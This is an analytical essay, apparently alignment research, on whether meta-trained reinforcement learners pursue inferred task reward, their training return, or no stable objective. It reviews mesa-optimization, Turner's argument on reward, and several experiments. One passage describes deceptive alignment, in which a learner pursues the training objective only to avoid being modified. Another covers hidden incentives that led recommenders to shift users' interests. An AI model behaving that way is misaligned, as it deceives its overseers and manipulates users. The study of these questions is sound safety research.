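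In their best demonstration of deliberate exploration, each trial gives the network five pulls on a set of eleven levers. One of the first ten levers, the target, pays 5, and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh never pays more than 1, but its payout reveals which lever is the target, with 0.2 meaning lever 2 and 0.9 meaning lever 9. On the first pull, the eleventh lever pays 0.55 on average, and any other lever pays 1.4. The trained network nevertheless pulled the eleventh lever first and then pulled the target four times, for an average total of 20.55. Trying the ten ordinary levers one by one until the target turned up, and then staying with it, would yield an average of 11.

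The inferred-reward reading can account for this choice only if the learner counts the task's reward over the whole remaining trial.

### Whether reward is the target

*Reward is not the optimization target* appears to contradict this reading. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing it without reward. He argues that reinforcement learning will not, in general, produce agents whose main goal is reward in this sense.

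Turner imagines a person who trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, which are mostly about trash. The AI may later learn what the button does, but training has never strengthened any computation aimed at getting it pressed, so the AI has no particular reason to seize the button.

Turner also answers the objection that training selects for high reward and must therefore produce agents that seek it. Turner replies that training equally selects for anything that reliably accompanies reward, such as the red doors in the earlier maze example. Similarly, evolution selected organisms for genetic fitness but did not produce organisms that optimize for it. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which include the algorithm Wang and colleagues used.

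Critics of the essay reply that even a model-free outer loop can produce an inner algorithm that maximizes reward. They compare two networks. The first has no inputs, trains on a machine whose left lever gives reward, and learns always to pull left. If someone freezes its weights and swaps the levers' rewards, it keeps pulling left. The second has a memory, receives its past rewards as input, and trains on machines whose rewards sometimes swap between levers. Even with its weights frozen, it pulls the wrong lever only a few times after a swap before switching to the other. If training had also included a light showing which lever gave reward, the second network would have learned to follow the light and could switch without first pulling the wrong lever. On this view, the choice of outer algorithm does not determine whether the trained network maximizes reward.

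This view and Turner's selection argument disagree less than they seem to. Turner's argument requires something other than reward that accompanies reward throughout training, and meta-training removes many of the candidates. Suppose each machine has two levers, one that pays 90 percent of the time and one that pays 10 percent, with the better side chosen at random. Always pulling left yields 0.5 per pull on average, while staying after a win and switching after a loss already averages 0.82 on the second pull. Neither lever consistently accompanies reward across machines, so the computation that leads to reward most reliably is one that works out which lever is better on the current machine. By Turner's own account of the mechanism, training should strengthen that computation. *Reward is not the optimization target* acknowledges that a broad curriculum may reinforce reward-based cognition,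 because it helps on every task while a task-specific habit helps only on one. The essay adds that such a curriculum selects just as strongly for agents that carry out the rewarded activities.

The critics' example does not show a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because completing the task on a gambling machine always coincides with receiving the payout, so the network never faces the choice in Turner's definition. The network that changes levers might be pursuing the payouts or the number that records them, and the inferred-reward reading requires only that it pursue the payouts. A comment on Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* proposes separate names for an "RL-trained agent" and a "reward-maximizer". It suggests that an RL-trained agent is less likely to become a reward-maximizer if it has no direct access to its rewards during training. Meta-trained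 networks usually have that access, which makes them a poor basis for generalizing about reinforcement learning in either direction.

### Storing a goal or pointing to one

Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways a mesa-optimizer can get information about the base objective. In the first, which they call internalization, the outer loop builds the objective into the weights. In the second, the information arrives through the inputs and becomes part of the learner's model of its environment. Training may then adjust the learner's objective so that it "points to" this part of the model. A taxi driver's goal works in the second way, because the rule "go where the passenger asks" stays the same while the destination changes with each passenger.

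The reward of the current task can't be internalized in this sense. In the picture experiment, the same two pictures could come up in two trials with opposite rewards, so no stored preference would be right in both, but a pointer would be.

Hubinger and colleagues compare the two arrangements in general terms. A pointer can make the learner simpler, because the environment supplies some of the information that the weights would otherwise have to hold. It also uses extra computation, since the learner has to gather that information during every run, and it is useful only once the learner has a model to point to. They consider this last requirement a serious obstacle, but it is much less serious in meta-learning, where a network cannot score well without extracting information about the current task from its inputs. The outer loop therefore rewards the first steps towards such a model whether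 or not a pointer develops.

A learner can also model a reward without having it as its goal. Hubinger and colleagues describe one such case, deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer with a different objective works out the base objective and pursues it only to avoid being modified. The mesa-optimizer must have an objective that extends beyond the next weight update, have some model of the selection it is under, and expect the threat of modification to end. Bandit training does not obviously encourage an objective that extends that far, since the outer return ends with the trial. In a footnote, they also raise the less exotic possibility that the information training puts into the weights may form only a prior on tasks, with no direct bearing on the mesa-objective. The derivation of the learner's prior from the sampled tasks is consistent with this, because it shows how the weights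 come to encode the prior but not that they encode a goal.

Whether a learner stores its goal or points to it also depends on how one describes the goal. If the goal is "as much reward as possible", the weights could store it, because it is the same in every trial, but if it is "the picture that is rewarded in this trial", they can only point to it, because it changes with the trial.

### Reward as one more observation

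Adam Scholl's 2020 post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* introduced many people in AI safety to this research. Botvinick, one of Wang's co-authors and then director of neuroscience research at DeepMind, described a second learning algorithm emerging "out of thin air". Some readers took this as evidence that mesa-optimization is likely and hard to avoid. Rohin Shah replied that it was "extremely basic RL theory". An agent that cannot observe which task it faces has to base its actions on its history, so a good training algorithm will produce a policy that does this.

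Another commenter argued that the last reward is part of the policy's input like any other. A network that plays Pong moves its paddle according to where the ball is, but this is no reason to think its goal changes when the ball moves. Likewise, when a network changes levers after a run of losses, its goal need not have changed. The commenter suggested a rule that could produce similar behaviour in the picture task: nine times out of ten, pick the picture that brought the highest reward over the last ten steps, and otherwise pick at random. Like the rough tally mentioned earlier, this rule involves no search. Hubinger, who had cited the same research as the closest thing to mesa-optimization, agreed that the results were not evidence about the networks' internal structure.

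The experiment with eleven levers gives this objection some unexpected support. The payout of the eleventh lever works as a code, so 0.9 is no better a sign than 0.2. Wang and colleagues even gave each possible reward value its own input unit, so nothing in the input itself marked 5 as larger than 1. The network learned to return to a lever that paid 5 and to leave one that paid 0.2 because the outer loop had adjusted its weights to produce that behavior, not because the reward signal itself made it prefer high numbers.

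Still, the objection is weaker than it first seems, because a learner can get its goal from an observation. The taxi driver learns the destination by hearing it, and the destination is still the driver's goal. How the learner uses the observation matters more. A simple rule attaches reward to the action that preceded it and repeats that action. A learner that pursues the task's reward attaches it to an outcome and chooses the action most likely to produce that outcome, even if a different action was just rewarded.

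The experiment in which the network's choices looked like planning tests this difference. A first action leads to one of two states, and one of these states gives a reward 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. The left action leads to the first state with probability 0.75, and the right action leads there with probability 0.25. Suppose the network goes right at the start of a trial, arrives in the first state, and receives a reward. Repeating the right action has an expected reward of 0.34, while switching to the left has 0.66, because the left action is more likely to lead back to the state that gave the reward. In such cases the trained network tended to switch, so it was not merely repeating successful actions, but it could still have been following a slightly more elaborate rule. Because the transition probabilities were the same in every trial, training could have stored the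 response "after a reward in the first state, go left" without the network ever evaluating an outcome.

Evidence from inside a network would help more. *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* reports a later experiment by the DeepMind group, which simulated a task in which monkeys chose between images whose chances of yielding juice kept changing. Some of the network's units seemed to encode the expected value of the options, based on recent experience. A commenter on the post pointed out that repeating the winner would take only one unit and is not optimal, whereas these networks appear to track the statistics that a Bayes-optimal agent needs. Both observations count against the crudest rules, but they don't settle whether the network pursues reward. In a task with one-step choices, an expected value is little more than a running tally, which a fixed rule could use just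 as well as a goal-directed search could.

### Predictions about new rewards

In *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, Hubinger proposes training an agent that observes its last reward, then changing the observed reward at test time. If the agent has internalized its objective, it should keep pursuing the old reward or do badly on both. If its objective refers to the reward signal it observes, it should pursue the new reward and do badly on the old one. Hubinger suggests comparing this agent with one that never observes its reward and one that is told in advance what reward each action will bring.

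Altering the reward signal can show whether a meta-trained network pursues a stored goal or responds to the signal. If it responds to the signal, the experiment cannot show whether it infers a goal from reward and pursues it, or treats reward only as an observation and has learned a collection of responses to reward histories. Both kinds of network will follow the altered signal if it resembles one that some training task could have produced. The two interpretations predict different behavior only when the network has to combine things that it never had to combine in training.

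In one possible experiment, a network chooses between two levers, one leading to a red room and the other to a blue room. Which lever leads to which room varies from trial to trial, and so does which room gives a reward. Each trial begins with the rewards switched off, so that the network can learn where the levers lead. The experimenter then places it in the rewarded room, where it receives a reward, and lets it choose a lever. Training leaves out one combination, in which the left lever leads to the red room and the red room is rewarded. So whenever the red room is rewarded in training, the right lever leads there.

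The test uses the missing combination. A learner that tracks where the levers lead and which room pays, and chooses the lever that leads to the payout, should pull left, whereas one that has stored "after a payout in the red room, pull right" should pull right. Pulling left would be hard to explain by responses fitted to particular histories, although it would not prove that the network searches through possible outcomes.

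Failure would be harder to interpret. The missing combination has zero prior probability, so the Bayes-optimal agent for the training distribution has no defined response to it. The experimenter could include the combination very rarely, but the outer loop could then learn the correct response directly from those examples. A network that pulled the right lever might also have wrongly inferred from the payout that this lever leads to the red room, and still be pursuing the payout there.

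## The view that the learner pursues the return it was trained on

The belief-value equation can also be read as describing a learner that pursues the outer return. For every belief $b$, it gives one number, $V_k(b)$, the highest return the learner can still expect before the trial ends. The learner tries to make that return as large as possible in every trial. When the rewarded picture changes in the picture experiment, this learner's goal stays the same, but it now has to choose the other picture to reach it.

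### One objective for exploring and exploiting

The main attraction of this view is that it explains both exploration and exploitation with a single motive, maximizing expected return over the trial. The agent gives up immediate reward for information when the information should bring in more reward over the remaining steps than the agent loses by exploring. Otherwise, it takes the reward and forgoes the information. Working out which task it faces is useful only as a way to increase return.

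In the earlier example, lever A pays 0.55 on average, and lever B's payoff probability is drawn from the uniform distribution. A is the better first pull if one pull remains, and B is better if two remain. The rewards and the learner's belief about B are the same in both cases, and only the number of remaining pulls differs.

The effect grows with the horizon. Suppose A gives an average reward of $c$ per pull. With two pulls left, trying B first yields an expected $\tfrac56+\tfrac{c}{2}$, against $2c$ for pulling A twice, so B is the better first pull when $c$ is below 5/9 (about 0.556). With three pulls left, the same reasoning gives $\tfrac{13}{12}+\tfrac{7c}{6}$ against $3c$, and the limit rises to 13/22 (about 0.591). If A's average reward is 0.58, a learner should therefore start with A when it has two pulls and with B when it has three. The outer loop, rather than anything about the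 levers, sets the horizon by ending every trial after a fixed number of pulls.

Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, trained recurrent networks on a similar choice. One lever always pays 0. The other has an average payoff $\mu$ that changes from trial to trial and comes from a normal distribution with mean −1, and its individual payouts scatter around $\mu$. Trying this lever costs a point per pull on average, but in some trials it is the better one. An agent that tries it $n$ times in a trial of length $T$, and then keeps it only if its estimate $\hat\mu_n$ is positive, can expect a return of

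$$-n+(T-n)\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\mu\,P(\hat\mu_n>0\mid\mu)\big]$$

In some settings the best $n$ is zero. If good levers are rare, or payouts vary so widely that the agent could not recognize a good lever in time, it should never pull the uncertain one. The trained networks matched this calculation. In some settings they explored and then settled on the better lever, and in others they always took the safe one, even in trials where the uncertain lever would have paid more. As Lange and Sprekeler lengthened the trials, networks explored in more settings.

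These results favour the view that the learner pursues the outer return, because training produced inference only where inference raised that return. The networks that never explored did not infer a task, so they had no inferred reward to pursue. A defender of the inferred-reward view could reply that these networks acted on the prior, under which the safe lever has the higher expected reward. But the defender would also have to take the length of the trial into account, since the same prior favours exploring when the trial is long enough.

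The match was imperfect. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks from different random starting weights in a setting near the boundary between the two regimes, where exploring was the better strategy. Some learned to explore, but others never tried the uncertain lever. Training had left those others at a local maximum, so the return they were trained on doesn't fully explain their behavior.

### Why the two views agree on training tasks

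The equation for a single choice, given earlier, extends to the whole trial. Split the trial at any step $t$. Let $R_{<t}$ be the reward before that step, $R_{\ge t}$ the reward from then on, and $P_\pi(h)$ the probability that policy $\pi$ leads to history $h$ by step $t$. Without discounting, the law of total expectation gives

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{<t}]+\sum_h P_\pi(h)\sum_M P(M\mid h)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{\ge t}\mid M,h]$$

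The inner sum is the posterior-expected return after history $h$. A policy that maximizes the outer return $J$ also maximizes posterior-expected return after every history it reaches. Otherwise, switching to a better continuation after one such history would raise one term of the outer sum and leave the others unchanged, which would raise $J$. Conversely, a policy that maximizes posterior-expected return after every history also maximizes $J$, because $J$ is the posterior-expected return after the empty history, where the posterior equals the prior.

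The posterior $P(M\mid h)$ does not depend on the policy because, as Ortega and colleagues require, the learner's own actions are not evidence about the task. The argument also depends on future rewards keeping the same relative weights throughout the trial, as they do with a constant discount per step.

A history $h$ with $P_\pi(h) = 0$ adds nothing to $J$, so training on the outer return does not constrain what the learner does there. The two views can imply different behavior at such histories. They can also differ when the trial length differs from training, when the reward signal no longer matches the reward that trained the weights, and when actions in one trial affect later ones.

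### When the horizon changes

Suppose a network trained on 20-step trials is given a 100-step trial. If its goal is the reward of the present task and it can tell that the trial will be longer, it should explore more at the start. But if its goal is the return over the 20 steps it was trained on, rewards after step 20 give it no reason to do so.

Lange and Sprekeler tested this in a small grid world with three rewarded objects. The least valuable object is always in the same place, the second most valuable can be in five places, and the most valuable can be in eleven. After finding an object, the network returns to its starting point. Networks trained on short trials walked to the fixed object repeatedly. Those trained on longer trials searched for the second most valuable object, and those trained on still longer trials searched for the most valuable one. When the test trial was longer or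 shorter than the training trials, the networks earned less reward per step, and the shortfall grew with the difference in length. In trials of the length they were trained on, the networks kept track of time well. If too few steps remained to reach the object they had been visiting, they switched to the nearer, less valuable one.

We would expect this behavior from learners that pursue the return of the trained trial, but also from learners that pursue the task's reward and are wrong about when the trial ends. Every training trial had the same length, so the learned prior assigns no probability to a longer one. A network that ignores step 21 may be indifferent to rewards after step 20, or it may act as if there will be none.

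*Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found no such loss. It trained an agent to work with unfamiliar partners for 50 steps and tested it for 500, and the agent's performance stayed stable throughout. But the best way to work with a partner one has figured out may be the same however long the work lasts, in which case the longer test did not require different behavior.

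A cleaner test is to tell the agent how many attempts it will get at each task, as in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). On held-out tasks, the agent's score on the first attempt was the same whether it had one attempt or eight. An agent that maximized its total score over eight attempts might give up some score on the first to gather information. The paper suggests that this sacrifice may not be worthwhile in these tasks, or that training may have discouraged it by counting the rewards of every attempt and discounting later ones. If the first explanation is right, the result is weak evidence about the agent's goal. If the second is right, the result is consistent with the agent pursuing the return it was trained on.

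An experiment can also keep the tasks fixed and change the return. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained the same small language model in two ways on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, on Minesweeper, and on a simulated shopping site. One version learned from the return of a single attempt. The other learned from a return that covered up to three successive attempts, with a discount of 0.6 per attempt, and wrote itself a short reflection after each failure. Both versions used the same number of training attempts per update. The table compares the multi-attempt version with the strongest single-attempt method, giving the percentage of tasks each solved within one, two and three attempts.

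| Task | Return covers | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | one attempt | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | three attempts | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | one attempt | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Minesweeper | three attempts | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Shopping | one attempt | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Shopping | three attempts | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

On Minesweeper and shopping, the model trained on the longer return did worse than the other model at first but much better by the third attempt. Both models were judged by the same measure of success on each task, so the difference has to come from training. It can't all be due to the return, however, because only one of the models had practised writing and using reflections.

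The training return can differ even more from the task's own reward. *MAGE* rewards each episode for its improvement on the one before, $R(\tau_n)-R(\tau_{n-1})$, where $R(\tau_n)$ is the task reward earned in episode $n$ and the reward before the first episode is set to zero. Summed over a trial, these differences cancel and leave only the task reward of the last episode. The actual objective also weights and discounts them, so the cancellation is not exact. A learner that pursued the plain sum would use earlier episodes only to do better in the last one, although the task rewards success in every episode equally.

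### Same rewards, different experience

In *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues kept the reward for each outcome the same but changed how the outer loop generated experience. Their agents choose between two urns of ten marbles each. A green marble is worth 1, a red one −1 and a white one 0. In training, the left urn holds marbles of a single colour and the right urn holds a random mixture. In the simplest version, the agent sees the contents of both urns, chooses one urn, and gets the reward for one marble from it.

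An ordinary simulator would draw that marble at random. To make agents sensitive to risk, the researchers had the simulator draw several candidates, look up the agent's own current value estimate for each, and favour the candidates with high estimates or those with low ones. With enough candidates, an outcome $o$ that would naturally follow action $a$ with probability $T(o\mid a)$ occurs instead with probability

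$$\rho(o\mid a)=\frac{T(o\mid a)\,e^{\beta \hat V(o)}}{Z}$$

Here $\hat V(o)$ is the agent's estimate and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A positive $\beta$ gives the agent good luck in training, and a negative $\beta$ gives it bad luck. For small $\beta$, the value that the agent learns for an action is approximately

$$\hat Q(a)\approx\mathbb{E}[\hat V(o)]+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}[\hat V(o)]$$

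with the mean and variance taken under the natural probabilities. A negative $\beta$ therefore works like a penalty on variable outcomes, although no such penalty appears in the rewards.

For example, an urn with five green and five red marbles naturally has an average reward of zero. At $\beta=-1$, once the agent's estimates match the rewards, green comes up only about 12 percent of the time and the average falls to −0.76. In this stream of experience, a mixed urn beats an all-white one only if its green marbles outnumber the red by more than $e^2$, or about 7.4, to one.

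At test time the left urn was always white, and the researchers tried all 66 possible mixtures in the right urn. Agents trained with $\beta=-1$ chose the white urn most of the time. As $\beta$ increased, agents chose the mixed urn more often, especially when its rewards varied widely. Agents trained with $\beta=0$ were nearly neutral, and Grau-Moya and colleagues tentatively attributed the remaining gap to noise in training or to the tendency of reinforcement learning to overestimate values. The same pattern appeared when the contents were hidden and agents had to learn them over 20 draws.

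A separate experiment dealt with ambiguity, where the agent lacks the information to assign probabilities. The researchers first trained 20 agents on urns with green, red and white marbles. These agents agreed about familiar urns but disagreed about urns with unfamiliar colours. Another agent then learned to choose between urns using only the mean and spread of the 20 agents' value estimates and its own past actions and rewards. Its training included blue marbles, which the 20 agents had not seen. The reward for blue was −1, 0, 1 or 2, depending on the run.

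The test used yellow marbles, which the agents had never seen. If blue had been bad in training, the agent avoided an urn more strongly the more yellow marbles it contained, and if blue had been good, the agent sought yellow out. Similar agents in a grid world collected more grey marbles, also new to them, after good experience with blue than after bad. The researchers varied the reward for blue, while yellow and grey had no reward in training.

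The behaviour of all these agents can be explained without assuming an unusual goal. An agent trained with $\beta=-1$ can be maximizing expected reward, given how marbles came up in its training, even though it looks risk-averse to someone who knows only the rewards and the contents of the urns. Likewise, avoiding yellow is sensible for an agent that has had bad results with unfamiliar things. Grau-Moya and colleagues resist reducing ambiguity aversion to a belief of this kind. They point to Daniel Ellsberg's experiments, in which people keep avoiding an urn of unknown contents after the winning and losing colours are swapped. No single belief about the contents can explain this. Grau-Moya and colleagues did not include such a swap in their own tests.

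If the learner pursues the return it was trained on, that return must mean an average over the experience the outer loop generated. The designer's rewards determine only part of that average, so two outer loops with the same rewards can favour opposite choices between the same two urns.

### Beyond the memory reset

In the standard setting, no action can affect a later trial, because the outer loop draws each task independently of what happened before. In practice, the effects of an action often persist after the reset. For example, a recommendation system still has the same users after its memory is cleared, and what it showed them yesterday influences what they click on today.

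Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learner exploits such effects even though its designer chose an objective that leaves them out. Their inner loop is an ordinary learning algorithm that adjusts weights, rather than a network with memory, and it counts only the current step's reward. Its horizon therefore ends at each step, just as a meta-trained network's horizon ends with the trial. In most experiments the outer loop is population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and at fixed intervals replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best.

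In their simplest test, a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by half a point and lowers the next one by a whole point. A learner that counts only the present reward should therefore defect, and without an outer loop the learners nearly always did. When population-based training served as the outer loop, they often cooperated, especially in large populations and with short intervals between replacements.

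Krueger and colleagues identified two causes. First, the outer loop can optimize over more steps than the inner loop. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximized total reward over the last $T$ steps, cooperation appeared only for $T$ greater than one. But population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of a single step, so the longer horizon can't be the only cause. Second, a learner's present action is correlated with its previous one. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to receive 0, while a steady defector receives −1/2. A method that judges learners by results therefore credits the present policy for conditions that the same policy created earlier.

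This second mechanism doesn't require an outer loop. Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the value of each action, ended up cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, although it too counted only the present reward. This happened only when the researchers prepared the starting conditions. Otherwise, the learner always defected.

Moving learners between copies of the environment at every step, so that another learner collects the benefit of each investment, returned cooperation to nearly the baseline level. In the least favourable case, with ten learners and an interval of one step, cooperation still reached 20 percent. The remedy failed in a simulation of news recommendation with ten types of users and ten types of articles, where population-based training selected recommenders for accuracy alone. Accuracy rose faster than without population-based training, but the mix of users and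 their interests also changed faster, which made the users easier to predict. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, the extra change appeared only when accuracy was above 60 percent.

In the prisoner's dilemma test, a single number determines how likely the policy-gradient learners are to defect. They have no model of the future and no plan, so their cooperation is evidence about what training selects for, not about whether they have a goal beyond the current step.

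Whether a meta-trained network learns to act for the benefit of later trials depends on how the outer loop assigns credit. A policy-gradient loop that credits each action only with later rewards in the same trial gives no credit for benefits to the next trial, even if the environment carries over. A loop that compares whole networks by their results over many trials can favour those that leave the environment in a good state for later trials.

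### Learning to seek reward by imitation

So far, every outer loop in this account of the outer return has trained on reward or on accuracy. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a network whose loss contains no reward at all. They ran a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on each of many tasks and saved its whole history, from its first clumsy attempts to its final policy. They then trained a Transformer to predict the algorithm's next action from the preceding stretch of history:

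$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_n\sum_t\log P_\theta\big(a^{(n)}_t\mid h^{(n)}_{t-1},o^{(n)}_t\big)$$

Here $n$ indexes the saved histories, $h_{t-1}$ is the history so far, including rewards, and $o_t$ is the current observation. The loss gives an action that received no reward the same weight as one that reached the goal.

In one test, the Transformer had to find an invisible goal on a 9-by-9 grid in episodes of 20 steps. With its weights frozen, it improved from episode to episode on new goals until it matched a network trained on return by the RL² method. In a simulated water maze, it came within 13 percent of such a network. It also did nearly as well as possible when it had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, although training had covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible tasks. A Transformer trained the same way but only on expert behaviour failed to improve in most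 settings. Near-optimal learning required a context of two to four episodes.

A network can therefore increase its reward over a trial without being trained on return, so such improvement is poor evidence that a learner pursues the outer return. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, by Lee, Xie and colleagues, studies another outer loop that doesn't train on return. This loop trains a Transformer to predict an optimal action, similar to the expert imitation that produces a Thompson sampler.

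This result is consistent with the view that the learner pursues whatever the outer loop optimizes. The outer loop optimized imitation, and the imitated algorithm improved with practice, so a good imitation also improves. If this explanation is right, the learner should improve at the pace of the histories it was trained on, including their wasted steps, whereas a learner that pursues reward should use each piece of evidence as soon as it can.

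The Transformer needed less data than the original algorithm, but this seems to come from the data it imitated rather than from pursuing reward. Laskin and colleagues attribute the difference to the training histories. The original algorithm had used many copies of the agent in parallel, and each copy's history shows fast improvement because it leaves out the data from the others. When they used a single copy, they kept only every tenth episode, so improvement in the training data was about ten times as fast as it had really been.

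Their bandit experiment supports the same conclusion. The imitator was trained to predict the choices of the Upper Confidence Bound algorithm, a standard method that favours levers with a high plausible payoff. Reward appeared mostly under the odd-numbered levers in training and mostly under the even-numbered ones at test time. The RL² networks did well only on the training pattern, whereas the imitator did nearly as well as the original algorithm on the reversed one. This is probably because the algorithm chooses from the payouts alone, so predicting its next choice doesn't depend on which tasks were common in training. The RL² networks had learned a prior that favoured odd levers because it raised their return in training.

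Even "imitation" may overstate what the Transformer does. The grid tasks differ only in where the goal is, and one rewarded step reveals its position. A network that returned to the place of the last reward, and otherwise wandered, would improve across episodes in much the same way.

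## The view that the learner has no stable objective

On the view that the learner has no stable objective, a meta-trained network may consist entirely of rules that refer to neither a task nor cumulative reward. The imitator follows such a rule when it goes back to where it last found a reward and otherwise wanders. Any statement of the network's goal would then only summarize its rules. Even a Bayes-optimal network could work this way, because Bayes-optimality constrains only which actions the network takes after each history.

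### A table that plays perfectly

In the earlier two-pull example with lever B drawn uniformly, the whole Bayes-optimal policy fits into three lines:

| History | Next pull |
|---|---|
| No pulls yet | B |
| B paid | B |
| B did not pay | A |

A device that stores these lines and looks up the right one is Bayes-optimal, even though it stores no probabilities and never compares the levers. Whoever wrote the table compared them, just as the designer of the bottle cap did the search in Hubinger and colleagues' example.

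Longer games need bigger tables. If both levers are unknown, the order of past outcomes doesn't matter, so the device only has to count the wins and losses on each lever. In a game of 20 pulls, it can face $\binom{23}{4}=8{,}855$ different sets of counts when choosing a lever, compared with about 370 billion histories. Such a device is a finite state machine, which means it has a limited number of states, a rule for moving between them, and an output for each. Ortega and colleagues describe the memory of a trained network as a state machine too.

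The usual design of these networks gives the view some support. Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, note that RL² networks have two output layers on top of their memory. One chooses actions, and the other estimates the return to help with training. The only part of the network built to estimate the return never chooses an action, and engineers discard it after training because it has no further use. However, training both layers shapes the memory they share, so information about the expected return may remain there.

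The view matters most for histories that never occurred in training. A learner with an objective could still choose whatever serves that objective, but a table has no entry for such a history. A network will produce some output, but as Ortega and colleagues point out, its transitions then depend on how well it generalizes, especially when the sequence is longer than any in training. Two networks with the same training score could respond differently, and on this view neither would be departing from a goal.

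### Comparing a network with a Bayes-optimal machine

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues looked for such state machines inside trained networks. They chose 14 kinds of task for which they could calculate Bayes-optimal behaviour. Ten were prediction tasks: three with coins, three with three-sided dice, and four with sources of continuous numbers. The other four were two-armed bandits, two with win-or-lose payouts and two with normally distributed payouts. Every trial lasted 20 steps. The networks were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, with 32 units per layer for prediction and 256 for the bandits. For each task, they trained ten networks from different starting weights.

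They first compared behaviour. For prediction tasks, they summed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's forecasts and the Bayes-optimal ones over the trial. For bandit tasks, they compared rewards instead, because a bandit can have several optimal policies. By both measures, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal agents.

They also measured how far each of the ten networks was from the others and from the Bayes-optimal agent during training. The networks differed at first and then approached Bayes-optimal behaviour in similar ways, although they learned to handle some parts of the trial before others. In the example trials shown, the networks continued to do well up to step 30, which is possible for a machine that keeps counting but not for a literal table for 20 steps.

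Networks that behave alike may still work differently inside, so the researchers borrowed a test from theoretical computer science. Let $g(x,s)$ be the state that a machine enters when it receives input $x$ in state $s$, and let $f(x,s)$ be its output. Machine $M$ simulates machine $N$ if there is a translation $\phi$ from the states of $N$ to the states of $M$ such that

$$\phi\big(g_N(x,s)\big)=g_M\big(x,\phi(s)\big),\qquad f_N(x,s)=f_M\big(x,\phi(s)\big)$$

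for every state that $N$ can reach. The first condition makes the two machines move in step, and the second makes them give the same outputs. Two machines that simulate each other are computationally equivalent.

Mikulik and colleagues used an approximate version. They trained a small neural network in each direction to translate states, then measured two errors. The state error is the distance between the translated states and the real ones. The output error is the difference in forecasts or rewards when the second machine acts from the translated states. The table gives median results for coins with uniformly distributed biases and for a bandit with two uniformly distributed levers. In both cases, the Bayes-optimal agent's state amounts to a set of counts.

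| Measure | Coin, untrained | Coin, trained | Bandit, untrained | Bandit, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in behaviour | 3.178 | 0.006 | 0.109 | 0.005 |
| Network to counts: state error | 0.343 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.023 |
| Network to counts: output error | 0.162 | 0.0006 | 0.114 | 0.002 |
| Counts to network: state error | 0.209 | 0.015 | 0.061 | 0.021 |
| Counts to network: output error | 0.152 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.104 |

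The Bayes-optimal agent simulates the trained networks well, giving nearly the same outputs as a network when the researchers translated that network's state into counts. The trained networks simulated the Bayes-optimal agent less well, and on the bandit they failed. When the trained network acted from translated counts there, its reward fell short by 0.104, about as much as an untrained network's.

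Mikulik and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to redundancy in the network's memory. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave the network in different states. A translation from network states to counts can send both states to the same counts, but a translation from counts to states gives only one state for each set of counts, so it can't reproduce both. If it minimizes squared error, its best output is a point between the two, which may be a state the network never enters. Training doesn't penalize this redundancy, because the network scores equally well with one state or two.

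The method may account for part of the failure. For the bandit, the researchers translated the counts into only the four directions in which the network's 512 state values vary most, and set all other directions to their averages. Those four directions cover 96 percent of the variation, but the network may depend on the remaining 4 percent.

The untrained bandit network has a state error of only 0.036, not much worse than the 0.023 it reaches after training. On one of the other bandits, the error even rose with training, from 0.028 to 0.040. The researchers suspect a "reservoir effect". A large recurrent network with random weights is likely to send each history to a different state, so its state is a complete record of its inputs, from which a flexible translator can recover the counts. The untrained network's output error is much higher, however, which shows that it makes no sensible use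 of this record. The fact that a Bayesian belief can be decoded from a network's activations is therefore weak evidence that the network acts on that belief.

### What the matched states contain

The states that match are sufficient statistics, which summarize the evidence about the present task. The match is not evidence of a separate objective alongside them. A defender of the third view can add that ten of the 14 tasks involve only prediction. Few people would say that a coin predictor has a goal, yet its states match the Bayesian ones at least as well as a bandit player's do, so this kind of match is poor evidence that the bandit player has one.

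The test is equally poor evidence against a stable objective. It compares quantities that change from step to step, but a goal that is the same in every trial could be stored in the weights and need not appear in the changing activations. A goal that changes with the task would be hard to separate from the evidence. On a two-armed bandit, for example, a state that encodes "the left lever probably pays more" could serve as a belief about the machine or as a representation of the learner's goal.

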